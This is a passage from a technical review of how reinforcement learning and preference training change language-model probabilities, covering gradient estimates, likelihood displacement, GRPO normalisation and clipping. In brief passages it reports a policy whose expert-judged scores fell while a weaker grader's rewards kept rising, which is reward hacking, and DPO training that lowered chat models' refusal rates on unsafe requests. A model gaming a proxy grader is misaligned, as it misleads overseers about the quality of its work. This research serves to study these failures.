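η‖∇J‖² · [1 − (Lη/2)(1 + 1/SNR)].

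L limits how fast the gradient can change, and SNR is the squared length of the average update divided by the variance of individual updates. In the example with one sample per update, 1 + 1/SNR equals 1/p. At p = 0.01, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the learning rate is a hundred times smaller than the exact gradient would allow. The bound assumes the worst case. Below p = 0.5, the curvature in this model makes the gain from a correct output larger than the linear prediction.

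In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) compared first-order predictions with the results of actual training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to write short stories of about 1,000 words, using rewards from a grader built from the same model. The aim was to raise the stories' scores from Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model that stood in for a human expert and scored stories from 0 to 100. The expert's scores were too expensive to use at every step, so Ye and Benton wanted to predict whether training on the weaker grader's rewards would raise them.

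Their main estimate is the first-order gain, computed with two different rewards. It is the inner product of the gradient of the expert's average score and the parameter update from the grader's rewards. They also derived an estimate that needs no gradients. It assumes that each story's probability changes in proportion to its current probability times the grader's advantage, independently of all other stories. The predicted gain is then proportional to the average product of the expert's score and the grader's advantage.

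Both estimates tended to be too high. Ye and Benton added up the predicted changes over a training run and found that they were overwhelmingly positive, even while the expert's scores were falling. The gradient-based estimate did predict a decline around step 560, but a much smaller one than occurred. Ye and Benton suggest that rewards can collapse much more suddenly than they rise, because a model may start to write incoherent or excessively long stories.

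Such failures could be hard to predict because they may be too rare to appear in the sampled stories. Each training step used 64 stories, eight for each of eight prompts. If one story in a thousand is incoherent, 94% of these batches contain no incoherent stories, and an estimate based on those batches cannot show that the update is making incoherence more likely.

The noise that Wu and colleagues removed may also have contributed. Ye and Benton describe computing the expert gradient by replacing the grader's rewards with the expert's. If both gradients come from the same sampled stories, their noise is correlated, which inflates the inner product whenever the grader and the expert tend to agree. Ye and Benton also trained with Adam, so the earlier caveat about adaptive optimizers applies. They ran only one or two seeds per method, although runs with identical data varied considerably.

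The gradient-free estimate also overstates the relative gain from prompts whose correct output is unlikely. In the independent-logit model, if the expert and the grader agree and a correct output has probability p, the estimate is proportional to p(1 − p), while the true first-order gain is p²(1 − p)². A prompt at p = 0.01 then appears to offer 1/25 of the gain of a prompt at p = 0.5, when the actual fraction is about 1/640. The estimate's assumption about how probabilities change would be exact if Ye and Benton had trained with the natural gradient, but they did not.

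First-order predictions can help rank options even when the predicted amounts are wrong. Ye and Benton found that, among graders built in similar ways, those whose advantages correlated more closely with the expert's usually led to better stories. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used first-order predictions to choose training problems. It computed the average gradient on a small set of trusted problems and trained on the candidates whose gradients had the highest cosine similarity to that average. Cosine similarity ignores gradient length, and the paper's tests supported using it over the full inner product. The method consistently beat selection by accuracy and other baselines when rewards were unreliable, when the training problems matched the target task poorly, and when many of the problems were of little use.

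Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that a linear approximation around the original model often reproduces a trained model's logits well. This suggests that the network's nonlinearity often doesn't rule out such predictions, even over the thousands of updates in a long training run. But J is not linear in the logits, which is why the prediction for the three-word example was too low at a learning rate of 1. Predictions added up over many steps also need fresh samples, because each update changes which outputs the policy produces.

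*Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this unreliability by checking each update afterwards against the model's recent performance. Such checks can show that an update failed to help, but not whether the likelihood of the sampled outputs was the reason. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Ye and Benton varied likelihood directly. Wu and colleagues' tasks differed in subject, difficulty and answer length all at once, while Ye and Benton followed a single policy as its outputs, their probabilities and their rewards changed together. Neither study therefore tested the predicted peak at one third.

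## Whether the probability of a whole answer can matter

No long answer has a likelihood near one third. For example, two 500-token answers whose token probabilities have geometric means of 0.9 and 0.85 have likelihoods of about 10⁻²³ and 5 × 10⁻³⁶. Read literally, Zhou and colleagues' own term, which is proportional to likelihood, would make the first answer about 10¹² times as useful as the second, although their tokens are almost equally likely. Both own terms are also far too small to affect training.

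### Many outputs without shared parameters

The exact gain formula for the independent-logit model leads to the same problem. Suppose N correct outputs share a total probability P equally, and M wrong outputs share the remaining 1 − P equally. Correct outputs earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, so J = P. Each correct output has probability P/N and advantage 1 − P, and each wrong one has probability (1 − P)/M and advantage −P. For an update on one correct output with w = 1, the two parts of the formula are

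π_y A_y = P(1 − P)/N,

Σπ²A = P²(1 − P)/N − P(1 − P)²/M.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

first-order gain = η P(1 − P)² (1/N + 1/M).

With one correct output and very many wrong ones, this is p(1 − p)². When P = 0.5, the gain is 0.025η with ten correct and ten wrong outputs, and 2.5 × 10⁻²¹η with 10²⁰ of each.

The gain is small even without the linear approximation. At a learning rate of 1, the update multiplies the trained output's probability by about e, which leaves it near 10⁻²⁰. Raising that probability to one half would require raising the output's logit by about 47, and the model would then have memorized a single answer. Larger batches don't solve this, because even the exact gradient gives a gain of only ηP²(1 − P)²(1/N + 1/M).

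Real models learn much faster than this. In one experiment in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025), GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 19% to 41%. Almost all of that learning must have come from cross terms, which arise because different answers share parameters.

### The gain when answers share parameters

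The first-order gain for one prompt can be rewritten so that the cross terms are easier to interpret. The probability-weighted sum of all scores is zero, so the advantage can replace the reward in the formula:

first-order gain = η w Σ π(y′|x) A(y′) s(y) · s(y′).

With rewards of 1 and 0, correct answers have a total probability of J and an advantage of 1 − J, while wrong answers have a total probability of 1 − J and an advantage of −J. Therefore

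first-order gain = η w J(1 − J) (K₊ − K₋),

where K₊ is the average inner product of the trained answer's score with the scores of correct answers sampled from the policy, and K₋ is the same average for wrong answers. This holds for any network. The own term is still there, as one contribution to K₊, but its weight is the answer's share of the total probability of correct answers. For a 500-token answer, that share might be 10⁻²³.

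So an update on a correct answer improves the model if the answer's score is more similar to the scores of other correct answers than to those of wrong ones. The answer's own probability can matter only indirectly, if more likely answers tend to have a larger K₊ − K₋.

A small change to the independent-logit model shows how much sharing can do. Give all correct outputs one extra logit in common, and all wrong outputs another. The gain becomes

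η P(1 − P)² (2 + 1/N + 1/M).

At P = 0.5 it is at least 0.25η, however many outputs there are. There is again a peak at P = 1/3, but P is now the model's success rate on the prompt, and the likelihood of the particular answer has almost no effect.

A real network may have parameters that make a useful first step or a check of the result more likely, both of which occur more often in correct answers. It has no parameter that marks an answer as correct. Features that correct and wrong answers share equally, such as a standard opening phrase, contribute the same amount to K₊ and K₋, so their contributions cancel.

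Sharing can also do harm. Shang and colleagues analyse a policy in which every output has a feature vector. If the vectors of the best output and a mediocre one have a negative inner product, reinforcing the mediocre output lowers the best output's logit. If the mediocre output's reward is low enough to give it a negative advantage, training on it raises the best output's logit instead.

### The tangent kernel

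Researchers call a table of inner products between gradients a tangent kernel. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use one to work out how training on one answer changes the probabilities of others. For a single token, their decomposition of the change in log-probability is

Δ log π ≈ −η · 𝒜 · 𝒦 · 𝒢.

The rightmost factor, 𝒢, is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the logits. For a policy-gradient update, it is minus w times the logit score. The kernel 𝒦 converts this gradient in the training context into changes in the logits in another context. Its entry for each pair of vocabulary items is the inner product of the two logits' gradients with respect to the parameters. 𝒜 then converts the changes in the logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting their probability-weighted average.

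For whole answers, the effects add up over every pair of positions. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives ten billion kernel entries for each pair, so the complete kernel is impractical to compute. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the decomposition to models that refuse harmless requests, considers only the first token of each answer and still uses an approximation to avoid running out of memory. The inner product of two complete scores takes much less computation because it needs only one gradient per answer.

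Ren and Sutherland mostly tracked the changes in probability directly. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probabilities of various other texts as answers to 500 of those prompts.

At first, supervised training on the preferred answers also raised the probability of paraphrases, rejected answers and unrelated English sentences, but these probabilities later fell. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to two opposing effects. Shared parameters raise the probability of text similar to the preferred answers, while the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 lowers the probability of everything except the preferred answers. The first effect weakens as the model learns the preferred answers. Random words and shuffled versions of the preferred answers, which share little with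 normal text, became less likely from the start.

Preferred answers to *other* training prompts also kept becoming more likely as responses to a given prompt, even though they did not answer it. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could cause some hallucinations. They also found that training on one text written by ChatGPT strongly affected the likelihood of other ChatGPT texts, whatever their meaning. Much of what answers share may therefore be style, which helps J only if correct and wrong answers differ in style.

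### The squeezing effect

Penalizing an unlikely token can take probability away from most of the vocabulary, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and an update with w = −1 penalizes the last one. The logits change by +0.60, +0.30, +0.09 and −0.99 per unit of learning rate. The probability-weighted average change is +0.448, and only the most likely token's logit rises by more than that. The table compares this with penalizing the second token.

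| Probability | Change when the update penalizes the 0.01 token | Change when the update penalizes the 0.30 token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +0.091 | +0.265 |
| 0.30 | −0.044 | −0.257 |
| 0.09 | −0.032 | −0.006 |
| 0.01 | −0.014 | −0.001 |

When the update penalizes the rarest token, the two middle tokens together lose five times as much probability as the penalized one. Ren and Sutherland prove that the most likely of the other tokens always gains probability. They also find that squeezing tends to be worse when the penalized token is less likely and when the distribution is more concentrated.

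They tested this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers by raising the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The answers came from a fixed dataset, so they were often unlikely under the model being trained. During DPO, the preferred answers, the rejected answers and paraphrases of both all became less likely.

To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland looked at the most likely token at each position of the preferred answer, given the tokens before it. Within eight passes through the data, the total log-probability of these tokens rose on average from −113 to −63. This multiplies the product of their probabilities by about 5 × 10²¹, but the product is still only about 10⁻²⁷. Moderate changes at many tokens can add up to a change this large in the probability of a whole sequence.

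Ren and Sutherland then made the rejected answers more likely before DPO by including them in the supervised training, which weakened the squeezing. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with the standard one before DPO and 69% after four passes. With Claude 3 as the judge, the figures were 47% and 60%. This may explain why preference training often works better on a model's own answers, which are usually more likely than answers from elsewhere.

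### When a preferred answer becomes less likely

The fall in the preferred answers' probability is evidence of shared parameters. A DPO update is proportional to s(y₊) − s(y₋), the score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. In the independent-logit model, the probability vectors in the two scores cancel, so the update raises the preferred answer's logit and lowers the rejected one's. This changes log π(y₊) by a positive multiple of 1 − π(y₊) + π(y₋), which is never negative. The preferred answer can therefore become less likely only if the two answers affect each other through the parameters.

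Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call such a fall likelihood displacement. They produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers in three models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The preferred token's probability fell in every run, by between 0.21 and 0.96. In OLMo-1B, training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, while "Yes" became more likely.

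In their explanation, the model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and computes each token's logit as the inner product of this vector with the token's output weights. Training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's weights minus the rejected token's weights. This raises the logit of any token whose weights point in that direction. "No" and "Never" probably have similar weights, so the subtraction cancels much of what they share, and the remaining direction may favour "Yes".

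In Yuan and colleagues' experiment with the labels "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred single-word answer did become more likely. Their theory of that case assumes the hidden embedding stays fixed, so it leaves out the mechanism that Razin and colleagues describe. Whether displacement happens with single tokens therefore seems to depend on the model and the words.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H₊ and H₋ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected answer, then

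CHES = H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖².

This is an easily computed proxy for comparing s(y₊) · s(y₋) with ‖s(y₊)‖². To first order, a DPO update makes the preferred answer less likely exactly when the dot product is larger than the squared norm.

Razin and colleagues sorted a preference dataset by CHES score, took five groups of 512 examples from across the range, and trained a separate copy of the model on each group. Preferred answers gained probability in the low-scoring groups and lost it in the higher-scoring ones, with larger losses at higher scores. Two other similarity measures, one that counted differences in wording and one that compared only the final hidden embeddings, did not predict these changes.

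The lost probability can go to harmful answers. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers the models had written. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. When they trained on only the 5% of examples with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rates did not fall.

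### Interference during reinforcement learning

Deng and colleagues found similar interference in GRPO, where the model samples its own answers. For each mathematics question, they sampled eight answers, made a single GRPO update, measured how the log-probabilities of the correct answers changed, and then restored the original parameters. They used three models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters.

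If long answers had independent logits, each correct answer's log-probability would rise by almost exactly the learning rate times its weight, whatever the wrong answers were. Instead, many correct answers gained very little, and some became less likely. When Deng and colleagues removed the updates on wrong answers, most correct answers gained more, some several times as much. In one model, though, some gained less, so the updates on wrong answers must have helped them.

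The correct answers that gained the least were often in the same group as wrong answers that were nearly right. In one example, the question was how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. The wrong answer listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of its list of odd numbers, so it reached 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalized every token of this answer, including the correct steps it shared with the right answer.

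To predict which questions would have this problem, Deng and colleagues scored them by comparing the hidden embeddings of correct and wrong answers. With this score, they identified 75% of the 15 questions with the smallest gains in each of two models, compared with 26% and 32% expected from random choice. This supports the idea that measurable similarity between answers determines how updates spread.

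Their remedy reduces the penalty on the tokens of wrong answers that most hold back correct ones. It raised average benchmark accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points in all five comparisons with plain GRPO. The largest gain came almost entirely from one benchmark, where the score rose from 35% to 47.5%, while two of the other four scores fell. Removing all updates on wrong answers lowered average accuracy from 41.1% to 39.8%, even though it usually made the sampled correct answers more likely. Raising the probability of particular correct answers therefore does not necessarily raise J.

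The likelihood of wrong answers may also matter. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theory to models that use search tools. According to its analysis, wrong answers hold back correct ones most when the two are similar and the policy assigns the wrong answers a low probability, because unlikely tokens have longer score vectors. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also applies the decomposition to GRPO and defines a measure for finding harmful tokens before an update.

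### How length affects likelihood and the score

Longer answers tend to have both a lower likelihood and a longer score. When the model samples each token from its own probabilities, that token's score averages zero, given everything before it. The scores of two different tokens are then uncorrelated, and their inner product is zero on average. The squared lengths therefore add up:

average ‖s(y)‖² = average of Σ ‖s_t‖²,

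where s_t is the score of the token at position t.

For example, if the score's squared length averages 0.2 per token, a 100-token answer has a score of length about 4.5, and a 1,000-token answer has one of about 14. At a geometric mean token probability of 0.9, their likelihoods are about 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The less likely answer has the longer score, even if every token in both answers has the same probability. This rule applies to averages over the policy's own samples, and may not hold for an expert's solutions or for correct answers considered separately.

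Some training methods divide each answer's update by its number of tokens. If an answer has T tokens and the squared length of each token's gradient averages c, this changes the typical length of the update from √(cT) to √(c/T), so longer answers get shorter updates. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* reports shorter gradients for longer answers, which this division would explain if those gradients come from log-probabilities averaged over tokens.

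Schwab proves that this division can make the average update lower J. In his example, a wrong answer of 100 steps has probability 0.1, a correct answer of one step has probability 0.1, and a correct answer of 100 steps has probability 0.8. Dividing by length gives the short correct answer 100 times the weight of the others. The short answer gains probability, mostly at the expense of the long correct answer, and the wrong answer also gains. J falls by 0.00031 per unit of learning rate. With these probabilities, J falls only if the other answers are at least 33 times as long as the short one. A difference in length between correct and wrong answers cannot make J fall unless lengths also vary among the correct answers or among the wrong ones.

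In Schwab's simulations, dividing by length lowered the average reward at first but led to a higher final reward than not dividing. He trained a small policy that had to choose between short and long sequences of actions, starting from an average reward of 0.855. After 512 samples, the average reward had fallen by 0.004 with division by length and risen by 0.021 without it. After 8,192 samples, it was 0.971 with division and 0.955 without. Schwab designed the task to produce the initial fall, so the simulation does not show how often such a fall happens in language models.

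In preference training, dividing by length can prevent a long rejected answer from making a short preferred one less likely. Suppose the preferred answer has one token and a score with norm 1, the rejected answer has four tokens and a score with norm 2, and the cosine between the scores is 0.6. Their inner product is 1.2, which exceeds the preferred answer's squared norm of 1, so a DPO update makes the preferred answer less likely. Yuan and colleagues derive the corresponding condition for methods that divide each log-probability by length. In this example, the division reduces the inner product to 0.3 and the rejected answer's squared norm to 0.25, while the preferred answer's stays at 1. The preferred answer now gains probability, but so does the rejected one, because 0.3 exceeds 0.25. When the norm of the score grows with the square root of length, dividing by the full length corrects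 too much.

Length also affects the CHES score. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between the hidden embeddings of different answers were positive, so a longer rejected answer tends to raise the score by adding more terms. Razin and colleagues therefore adjusted the score for length when they filtered the refusal data.

### Whether likelihood per token is a better predictor

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, tracks a model's confidence by averaging the log-probability over tokens, which makes answers of different lengths easier to compare. Using this average instead of the whole answer's probability can change which of two answers counts as more in-distribution. A 300-token answer with a mean token probability of 0.85 is about 50 times as likely as a 500-token answer with a mean of 0.9. The shorter answer is therefore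 more in-distribution by Zhou and colleagues' definition, although the longer one is more in-distribution by the per-token average.

Likelihood per token could plausibly predict the gain because an answer made of likely tokens resembles what the policy already writes, so its score may have larger inner products with the scores of the policy's other answers. An expert's solution in an unfamiliar style may have a long score that mostly affects text the policy rarely produces. This could explain, without the own term, why models in Zhou and colleagues' experiments learned more from their own explanations. However, the gain depends on the difference between K₊ and K₋, and a familiar style could increase both equally.

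An average can also hide the token that contributes most to the update. Suppose two answers each have 500 tokens. In the first, 499 tokens have probability 0.99 and one has probability 0.001. In the second, every token has probability 0.976. Their average log-probabilities are the same. But if each token's score has length 1 − π and the scores are perpendicular, the squared length of the first answer's score is almost four times that of the second's, and a single token accounts for 95% of it. Whether an update on the first answer helps therefore depends almost entirely on whether updating on that token makes other correct answers more likely.

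Researchers could settle the question by measuring the own term and the cross terms in a real model. For each prompt, they would collect correct answers from several sources, such as the model itself, its explanations of a known result, and human experts. They would sample a separate set of answers from the policy, grade them, and compute the inner product of each collected answer's score with each sampled answer's score. For each collected answer, the average of these products over the correct samples is K₊, and the average over the wrong samples is K₋. They would calculate the own term from the collected answer's likelihood and the norm of its score. By comparing answers of similar length, they could test whether K₊ − K₋ rises with likelihood per token.

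The sampled set has to exclude the answer under test, because in a set of 64 samples that answer would count as if its probability were 1/64 instead of 10⁻²³, and its own term would dominate the estimate. In Schwab's three-answer example, an estimate that made this kind of error by reusing the same samples had the wrong sign on average for every batch size from 2 to 49. His corrected estimate, which multiplies only quantities from different samples, had the right sign in 75% of batches of 32 and 95% of batches of 512. A measurement on a language model might therefore need hundreds of sampled answers per prompt.

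One could test the predictions with Deng and colleagues' procedure, which makes one update and then restores the parameters. They measured the same correct answers they had trained on, so their results include the large effect that training on an answer has on its own log-probability. Measuring newly sampled correct and wrong answers instead would remove that effect and show how much the update affects other answers.

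## How normalisation, clipping and reused samples change the relation

So far, we have assumed simple weights and an update to the same policy that sampled the answer. In practice, GRPO divides advantages by a standard deviation and often makes several updates on one batch of samples. It also ignores tokens whose probability has moved too far, and an optimizer rescales the resulting gradient. These changes affect how much likely and unlikely outputs contribute to the update.

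### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose a share p of a group's answers is correct, with rewards of 1 and 0. The rewards have mean p and standard deviation √(p(1−p)), so GRPO gives each correct answer the weight

(1 − p)/√(p(1−p)) = √((1−p)/p),

and each wrong answer the weight −√(p/(1−p)). If one answer in sixteen is correct, it gets a weight of 3.87, and each of the other fifteen gets −0.26.

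With one correct output and thinly spread wrong ones, an update with w = 1 has a first-order gain of ηp(1−p)². Using GRPO's weight instead gives

first-order gain = η p^(1/2) (1−p)^(5/2).

The derivative of the logarithm of this expression is 1/(2p) − 5/(2(1−p)), which is zero at p = 1/6, so the peak moves from 1/3 to 1/6. The table gives the gains per unit of learning rate.

| p | Weight of a correct answer | Weight of a wrong answer | Gain with w = 1 | Gain with GRPO's weight |
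|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.055 | 0.213 |
| 1/6 | 2.24 | −0.45 | 0.116 | 0.259 |
| 1/3 | 1.41 | −0.71 | 0.148 | 0.210 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 15/16 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.0037 | 0.0009 |

In the earlier model with shared logits, the peak is also at 1/6, but p is the success rate on the prompt.

The average update for a whole prompt peaks elsewhere. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, show that for any network its length, leaving out η, is

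√(p(1−p)) · ‖average score of correct answers − average score of wrong answers‖.

If no token's score is longer than B and no answer has more than T tokens, neither average score can be longer than BT. The length of the update is then at most 2BT√(p(1−p)), which is largest at p = 1/2. Without the division by the standard deviation, the bound is 2BT·p(1−p). At p = 0.01, the first bound is about 1/5 of its maximum and the second is about 1/25. These are upper limits, and the actual length also depends on the distance between the two average scores, which varies from prompt to prompt.

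The division therefore speeds up learning from rare successes, though less than maximizing log p does. In the earlier two-output example, raising p from 0.001 to ½ took 506 units of time when maximizing J and 4.0 when maximizing log p. With division by the exact standard deviation, it takes 32.

Real groups are too small for this. In a group of 16, a correct answer never has a weight above 3.87, and the average update is at most 3.87 times ∇J. Raising p from 0.001 to ½ then takes at least 130 units. At p = 0.001, most groups contain no correct answer, so every advantage is zero. Advantages are all zero whenever all G answers get the same reward, which happens with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. For 16 answers, this is 98% at p = 0.001, 85% at p = 0.01 and almost zero at p = ½.

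Mahrooghi and colleagues used this result to choose training problems. A small language model predicts the standard deviation of the rewards for eight randomly chosen questions, and training usually uses the question with the highest prediction. After the same number of steps on a dataset of more than 3 million mathematics problems, five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters were 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points more accurate with this method than with plain GRPO. Across four random seeds, one model averaged 44.5% with the method and 40.3% without it. The method also produces fewer wasted groups, in which all the rewards are identical, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit comes from larger gradients.

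Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, interpret dividing by the standard deviation of rewards as an automatic step size. For a simplified policy with one correct answer per prompt, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's expected reward is at most a constant times p(1−p), where p is the prompt's success rate. Prompts with success rates near 0 or 1 therefore have flatter objectives, on which larger steps are safe. If prompts do not interfere with one another, GRPO has a better convergence guarantee than the same update without the division whenever the standard deviation averages less than 0.4.

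In the experiments, the division helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no statistically detectable difference at 7 billion. The benefit appeared once success rates varied widely between prompts. This makes sense, because if every prompt had the same success rate, the division would multiply all updates by the same number.

### How clipping limits unlikely tokens

GRPO takes its clipping rule from PPO. For a token with importance ratio ρ and advantage A, the rule maximizes

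min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearest limit. If A is positive, the token contributes no gradient once ρ exceeds 1 + ε. If A is negative, it contributes none once ρ is below 1 − ε. A token that has moved in the wrong direction keeps its gradient, so later updates can correct it.

The usual value of ε is 0.2, so a token that had probability 0.01 when the policy sampled it can rise to 0.012 before its own updates stop. The upper limit never stops a token that started above about 0.83, because the limit is then greater than 1. For a token that started at 0.9, it is 1.08. Updates on other tokens can still push a token's probability past the limit.

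Ratios start again at 1 with each new batch of samples, so the limit slows an unlikely token's growth but doesn't stop it. A token raised exactly to the limit in every batch would grow from a probability of 0.01 to above 0.5 in 22 batches. Whether the limit is unfair to unlikely tokens depends on the measure, as it did for single updates. It allows a token at 0.01 a far smaller absolute gain per batch than one at 0.5, but the same gain of 0.18 in log-probability.

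*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the upper limit makes a model's answers less varied. In its early GRPO runs, entropy fell quickly and the answers to some prompts became nearly identical. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, so a token's probability needs only 16 batches to climb from 0.01 to 0.5. It keeps the lower limit at 0.8, because lowering it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero.

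Entropy stayed higher with the higher limit. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) and *Part I* (2025) also report that the higher limit slows the loss of entropy, *Part I* for models that had already been aligned. The effect on accuracy is less clear. *DAPO* added its techniques to GRPO one at a time and tested a 32-billion-parameter model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The higher limit raised the score from 36% to 38%, which is less than one extra problem on a set of 30.

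The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came with dynamic sampling, which replaces prompts whose answers were all correct or all wrong. Those prompts have no gradient, so replacing them with ones that do makes the update less noisy without changing how the remaining prompts compare with one another.

Other methods change the clipping rule. According to *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), TDPO sets different limits for likely and unlikely tokens, and CISPO caps the importance ratio but keeps every token's gradient.

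### Samples from an older policy

Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because every ratio is exactly 1. It matters when a training procedure makes several updates before sampling again. DAPO generates 8,192 answers at a time, divides them into 16 parts and makes one update on each. By the last update, the policy has changed 15 times since it generated the answers.

Each answer is used only once, so a token in the last part has not yet had an update of its own. If its ratio is already above the limit, updates on *other* answers have raised its probability. How much such updates move a token depends on its score. To first order, the relative change in a token's probability is the inner product of its logit score s with the change in the logits. If the logits change independently, with mean zero and the same variance σ², then

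variance of ρ = σ² ‖s‖².

Yang and colleagues' bounds on ‖s‖ therefore imply that the variance for a token with probability π is proportional to (1−π)², to within a factor of two. The tokens whose updates move the logits furthest are also those whose probabilities change most under other updates.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* derives this relationship and tests it on 54,173 tokens. The fitted exponent was 1.90 ± 0.14, close to the predicted 2. In the fit, the ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.07 for a very unlikely token and 0.008 for a token with probability 0.9. More updates per batch widen both distributions, and the ratios of unlikely tokens reach the clipping limits first.

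In runs with 16 updates per batch and ratio limits of 0.8 and 1.3, clipping removed 35–50% of the tokens with probabilities below 0.4, but only 5–15% of those with probabilities above 0.8. A token with a probability above 0.8 cannot reach a ratio of 1.3, so the clipped tokens in that range must all have had negative advantages.

The paper uses this to explain the reversal it measured, in which likely tokens dominate the gradient once training is far off-policy. It estimates the average contribution of tokens with probability π as

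(1−π) · μ(π) · H(τ),

where τ is the standard deviation of log ρ and μ(π) describes how strongly the advantage is related to the ratio. H grows like τ² at first, reaches a peak, and falls towards zero as more ratios pass the limits. Unlikely tokens have the largest τ, so their contribution passes its peak first.

Besides the independent changes in the logits, the derivation makes several assumptions:

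- The ratio follows a log-normal distribution with mean 1. A normal distribution leads to the same qualitative result.
- The advantage is proportional to log ρ plus a small correction, without any noise. Tokens that have become more likely therefore generally have positive advantages.
- Likely tokens do overtake unlikely ones at some point. The paper checks this numerically for one typical mix of token probabilities but does not prove it in general.

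The assumption about advantages is the least realistic. It would make every advantage zero on the first update, when every log ρ is zero. The formula therefore cannot describe fully on-policy training, which follows the simpler rule that a token's score has length of about 1 − π. The formula also averages positive and negative contributions, which can cancel, whereas the reversal was measured in gradient norms. The measurements support the reversal more directly than the formula does.

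Clipping may also change the update's direction. In the paper, a clipped off-policy gradient and an on-policy one had nearly equal norms, but the angle between their main directions averaged 47°. Some of that angle could be due to sampling noise.

### Two remedies that seem to conflict

The reversal is meant to resolve a contradiction between two ways of weighting tokens. Yang and colleagues improved training by giving unlikely tokens less weight. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, improved it by training only on tokens from high-entropy positions, and those tokens are often unlikely.

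Wang and colleagues measured the entropy at more than a million positions in answers by Qwen3-8B. It was below 0.01 at just over half of them and above 0.672 at a fifth. The high-entropy positions often held words that can change the direction of the reasoning, such as "however", "since" and "suppose", while the low-entropy ones often completed a word or a formula. The expected squared length of the score is below 0.01 wherever the entropy is below 0.01, by the earlier bound 1 − e^(−H), so training on the tokens at those positions could hardly change the model.

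They then trained models with DAPO, using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on the 2024 examination and 11.0 on the 2025 examination. The 14-billion-parameter model gained about 5 points on each, and the 8-billion-parameter model performed about the same. Training on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

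*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* points out that Yang and colleagues made 2 updates per batch of samples, while Wang and colleagues made 16. With 2 updates, unlikely tokens dominate and make training noisy, so damping them should help. With 16, clipping already removes many of these tokens, so damping the rest should do more harm than good.

The two selection rules also differ in a way unrelated to the number of updates. If the policy assigns two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.056. When it samples the unlikely token, Wang and colleagues' rule leaves that token out, and Yang and colleagues' rule damps it. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90, and Wang and colleagues' rule keeps the token whichever one the policy samples. The paper similarly found that the clipped tokens were mostly unlikely tokens at low-entropy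 positions, so the two remedies partly agree.

To test the explanation, the paper trained models with both remedies and both numbers of updates. It also introduced Adaptive Clip Policy Optimization (ACPO), which sorts tokens into five groups by probability and sets

ε = 0.2 + 3 × (standard deviation of the ratios in the group).

The table shows accuracy in percent. "Damping" combines Yang and colleagues' two methods. In Countdown, the model must reach a target number using arithmetic. HiTab contains questions about tables.

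| Task and model size | Updates per batch | Damping | High-entropy tokens only | DAPO | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 2 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 38.7 | 39.9 |
| Mathematics, 7B | 16 | 26.5 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 38.7 |
| Countdown, 3B | 2 | 65.8 | 70.6 | 73.3 | 75.7 |
| Countdown, 3B | 16 | 57.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 76.3 |
| HiTab, 7B | 2 | 68.9 | 64.3 | 68.4 | 69.8 |
| HiTab, 7B | 16 | 66.6 | 61.8 | 65.8 | 66.6 |

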